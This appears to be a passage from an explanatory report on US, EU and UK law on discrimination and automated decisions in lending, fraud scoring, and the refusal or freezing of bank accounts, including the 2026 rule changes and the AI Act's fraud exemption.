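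The National Urban League, a civil rights group, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second lawsuit in the federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. They are challenging all three of the rule's main changes, according to the announcement *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). NCLC, which published the announcement, is one of the organizations representing them, so its account of the law is also an argument for their side.

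Another change narrows Regulation B's ban on discouraging people from applying because of a protected characteristic. The ban used to cover acts and practices, but it now covers only statements, including images. NCLC warns that this will make it easier for lenders to show advertisements for their best loans only to certain groups. Data on refusals would not reveal this because they leave out people who never apply.

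#### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces ECOA against many lenders that aren't banks. In August 2026 it announced in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* that it would stop bringing disparate-impact cases of any kind. It still intends to pursue intentional discrimination under ECOA.

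The statement also criticizes two common measures, the four-fifths rule and BISG estimates of race. Without such estimates, regulators could hardly detect a racial gap in credit card approvals, intentional or not.

#### Mortgages and state law

Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims because the Supreme Court interpreted the Fair Housing Act itself in *Inclusive Communities*. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has set out the three-step test in a regulation since 2013. On 14 January 2026 it proposed to repeal the regulation and leave the standard to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concludes that repeal would leave the protection in place but could make it harder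 to enforce.

For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, state law now matters more. The National Consumer Law Center counts credit discrimination laws in every state except Mississippi, though not all of them cover disparate impact. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule that covers lending and automated decisions, and the rule has drawn a legal challenge. Maryland added protection against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. In September, 14 state attorneys general promised in guidance to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other areas, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

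Massachusetts had already used its own law against a credit model. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, an online lender that refinances student loans. She alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. She also alleged that Earnest automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status and sent some applicants inaccurate reasons for their refusal.

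The settlement requires Earnest to test its models and keep records of how they work. No court decided whether the college default rate met a legitimate business need, so other lenders can't tell from the case whether they may use it. A good borrower from a college with many defaulters would score worse because of other people's loans, but the rate may still help predict repayment.

#### Separate thresholds and fairer models

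A US lender that sets different thresholds by race or sex commits disparate treatment, whichever group benefits. ECOA has an exception for special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Lenders could once limit such a program to black applicants, for example, but the 2026 rule stops for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

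Other parts of the federal government have also turned against these programs. In August 2026, seven agencies withdrew a joint statement that had encouraged them, according to NCUA's *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission of 2022 Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026). HUD has been investigating Wells Fargo over programs meant to help households of colour buy homes. *Attorney General Bonta Supports Fair Lending Programs and Practices* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, reports that state attorneys general wrote to the bank in November to oppose the investigation.

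Unlike race, age may be used in a statistically sound credit-scoring system, but the system may not count it against applicants aged 62 or over. Lenders may also consider age to favour these applicants, so a more lenient credit threshold for 65-year-olds can be lawful when the same concession to a racial group would not be.

It is less clear whether a lender may choose one finished model over another because it has a smaller racial gap. The chosen model applies the same rule to everyone, so no applicant gets a different threshold because of race. But the lender picked it partly for its effect on racial groups, and the Bureau's new wording covers criteria intended to help a group as well as those intended to harm one. Some commenters asked the Bureau to confirm that lenders could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance. The Bureau did not forbid this, but it did not add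 the confirmation they wanted.

#### European law on credit decisions

EU directives forbid discrimination by race or sex in access to services, including indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact. A lender can defend a neutral rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. Separate thresholds by race would be direct discrimination, which cannot be defended this way.

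A new Consumer Credit Directive extends protection to other characteristics, including age, though lenders may still offer different terms for objective reasons. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

In a Finnish case from 2018, a lender refused a man credit for an online purchase based on statistics about his age, sex, first language and place of residence, without examining his own income or finances. He had no record of missed payments, and would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. Finland's discrimination tribunal ordered the lender to stop this practice and threatened it with a fine of €100,000.

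The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made entirely by software that have legal or similarly serious effects. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the applicant explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the applicant can ask for a person to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. People can also have inaccurate data corrected.

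The Consumer Credit Directive goes further in one respect by giving applicants a right to an explanation and a human review whenever their creditworthiness assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data. A lender can't avoid these duties by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023 by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case involved a German woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since the bank chose whether to lend. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the bureau could refuse to explain the score because it hadn't made the decision, while the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the bureau had calculated it.

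In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which an Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. It said the customer must be able to understand which data the assessment used and how. Handing over a complicated formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the scoring company claims a trade secret, a regulator or court has to weigh that claim against the customer's right to an explanation.

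The AI Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk because they affect access to money and essential services and may perpetuate past discrimination. Developers must examine their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it. Lenders must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and must explain its role in a decision to anyone harmed by that decision.

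These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, backed a new date of 2 December 2027.

### A loan refused on suspicion of fraud

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers every aspect of a credit transaction, so it applies even when a lender refuses a loan based on a fraud model instead of a credit model. The lender must still give reasons, but it may tell the applicant only that it could not verify their identity, even if the model had penalized a new phone number.

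The rule that lets lenders use age in credit scoring applies to systems that assess creditworthiness, so it may not cover fraud models. If a model raised people's fraud scores simply for being over 50, a lender using it for credit cards would risk a claim of disparate treatment.

Removing age from a fraud model could still leave much of the gap between age groups. Before July 2026, an older applicant could have challenged the remaining gap in a credit card fraud check as disparate impact under Regulation B. Federal regulators no longer accept that argument, and the Fair Housing Act, which applies to mortgages, doesn't cover age. The age gap is the best-documented gap in fraud models, but it is among those that federal regulators are now least likely to act on.

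Correcting the data can also be difficult. If a fraud score counts as a consumer report, the applicant can get a copy of the file behind it and dispute errors. Some companies that sell identity and fraud checks say their products are not consumer reports. A score that a bank produces from its own records is not a consumer report.

#### The exemption in the AI Act

The AI Act lists systems that assess creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". The preamble gives little justification for the exception, stating only that systems provided for by EU law to detect fraud in financial services should not count as high-risk.

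Lawmakers probably saw fraud detection as a protection for customers, and EU payment rules already require banks to monitor transactions for signs of fraud. Lawmakers may also have worried that disclosure would help thieves. These are good arguments against publishing a model's inputs, but much weaker ones against testing it for bias, since a bank could do that confidentially.

The exemption applies however seriously a model affects people. Someone refused a credit card goes without it whether the fraud model or the credit model was responsible, but only the credit model has to meet the Act's standards for data, oversight and explanation. Software that only confirms a person is who they claim to be, such as by matching a selfie to an identity card, is also exempt from the high-risk rules on biometrics. An honest applicant could therefore fail both an identity check and a fraud check without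 encountering a system that the Act treats as high-risk.

Exempting fraud models also makes it harder to test them for racial gaps. The GDPR tightly restricts the use of data on race, religion and health. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, but it does not class fraud models as high-risk. The Commission's November 2025 proposals would extend that permission to other AI systems.

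A bank that refuses people with high fraud scores and also uses those scores to set credit limits may not be able to rely on the exemption, because the scoring model arguably also assesses creditworthiness.

The GDPR and discrimination law still apply to fraud models. Automatically refusing someone as a suspected fraudster is likely to count as a serious effect, so the applicant can usually ask for a person to review the case. The reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests that a company selling fraud scores may itself be making automated decisions if banks rely heavily on those scores. However, the GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as a purpose for which national laws may authorize automated decisions, and such laws can set their own safeguards.

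### An account refused

ECOA covers credit, which it defines as the right to put off paying a debt. An ordinary deposit account doesn't give the customer that right, so ECOA doesn't cover a refusal to open one. If the application also includes a credit card or an overdraft line, ECOA covers that part. Two people refused by the same fraud model could therefore have different rights if only one of them also applied for a card.

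A federal civil rights law from 1866 guarantees everyone the same right to make contracts regardless of race, including contracts with banks. But NCLC notes that it requires proof of intentional discrimination. It would help someone whose bank refused people with certain surnames because of their ethnicity, but not someone refused by a model that used a proxy for race without the bank intending it. No general federal law prohibits banks from refusing someone a deposit account because of their age.

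In 2022 the CFPB tried to fill this gap by treating discrimination as an "unfair" practice under consumer protection law. It gave the example of a bank that denied someone a checking account because of their race. A federal court in Texas rejected this approach in 2023. In its 2026 statement, the FTC took a similar view of its own powers and ruled out discrimination claims under the general ban on unfair practices.

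The Bureau has since promised to act against discriminatory "debanking", the refusal or closure of accounts for reasons such as a customer's religion or politics. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* reports that this effort could test the limits of the Bureau's authority. Unless a case involves credit, the Bureau may need a legal theory much like the one the Texas court rejected. State law may offer more protection, since New Jersey's disparate-impact rule also covers places of public accommodation, which could include banks.

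Applicants also have only a weak right to know why they were refused. If the bank relied on a report from an account-screening agency, it must name the agency and tell the applicant how to get a copy of the report and dispute errors. If it relied only on its own fraud model, federal law generally doesn't require any explanation. The applicant may not learn that the bank suspected fraud, and has no federal right to a human review.

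The Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives EU residents, including asylum seekers and people without a fixed address, a right to a basic bank account. The account allows deposits, withdrawals, transfers and card payments but need not include credit. Banks may not discriminate against applicants by nationality, place of residence or any characteristic protected by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, including race and age.

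A bank that offers these accounts must open one or refuse within ten business days of receiving a complete application. It must refuse if opening the account would break money-laundering rules, and member states can let it refuse people who already have a similar account in the country. In most cases, it must give the specific reason for a refusal in writing and explain how to complain.

A high fraud score isn't in itself a reason to refuse an account. The bank must refuse if it can't verify the customer's identity, but a statistical resemblance to past fraudsters doesn't mean that verification has failed. An honest applicant who can prove their identity should therefore be able to get an account despite being flagged. The right is less useful if the applicant doesn't know about it, or if the bank describes its suspicion as a money-laundering concern, which can justify both refusing the account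 and withholding the reason.

From July 2027, new EU rules will require meaningful human intervention when banks use automated systems in money laundering checks to refuse or end a customer relationship. Customers will be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it, but not to learn about any report the bank made to the authorities.

### An account frozen

US banks mostly set their own terms for freezing deposit accounts, through their contracts with customers. Federal rules limit how long banks can hold deposited cheques, but there is no comparable general limit on freezing an account over suspected fraud. The ban on disclosing reports made to the authorities also applies when a bank freezes an account.

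Someone who reports an unauthorized electronic payment has clearer rights. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. If it denies the claim, it must explain its findings and, if asked, supply the documents it relied on. It can't replace the investigation with an automatic denial, as Bank of America did with unemployment benefits. Regulators can also treat a careless account freeze as an unfair practice without showing that it affected one group more than another.

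ECOA requires a bank to give reasons for adverse action. Freezing a credit card can count as adverse action if the bank ends the account or worsens its terms, but declining a payment in a shop usually does not. A customer whose card keeps being declined because a fraud model flags too many legitimate payments may therefore never receive an explanation.

Under EU payment law, a bank may block a card or other means of payment for objective reasons, such as suspected fraud, if its contract with the customer allows this. It must tell the customer about the block and the reasons for it, beforehand if possible and otherwise immediately afterwards. It does not have to do so if this would compromise security or break another law. Once the reasons no longer exist, it must lift the block or replace the card.

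A bank can close a basic account only on listed grounds, such as the customer deliberately using it for illegal purposes or giving false information to obtain it. A suspicious score isn't enough, because the bank has to show what the customer did.

### Where British law differs

The UK's Equality Act forbids indirect discrimination by age as well as by race and sex. Financial firms may still use age to assess risk if they base the assessment on relevant information from a source they can reasonably trust. A bank that wanted to use age in a fraud model would need good evidence that age predicts fraud.

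Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and has loosened the data-protection rules it inherited from the EU. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, firms can automate most significant decisions without meeting any of the GDPR's three conditions. They must still tell people about the decision, let them contest it, and let them ask for human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity or health.

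The largest UK banks must offer basic accounts. For contracts made since 28 April 2026, banks generally have to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account, though there are exceptions, including for suspected serious crime. Banks can delay an outgoing payment by up to 72 hours beyond the usual limit if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is defrauding the customer. An honest customer whose payment is wrongly flagged should therefore wait days, rather than the weeks or months that some Americans waited for their benefits.
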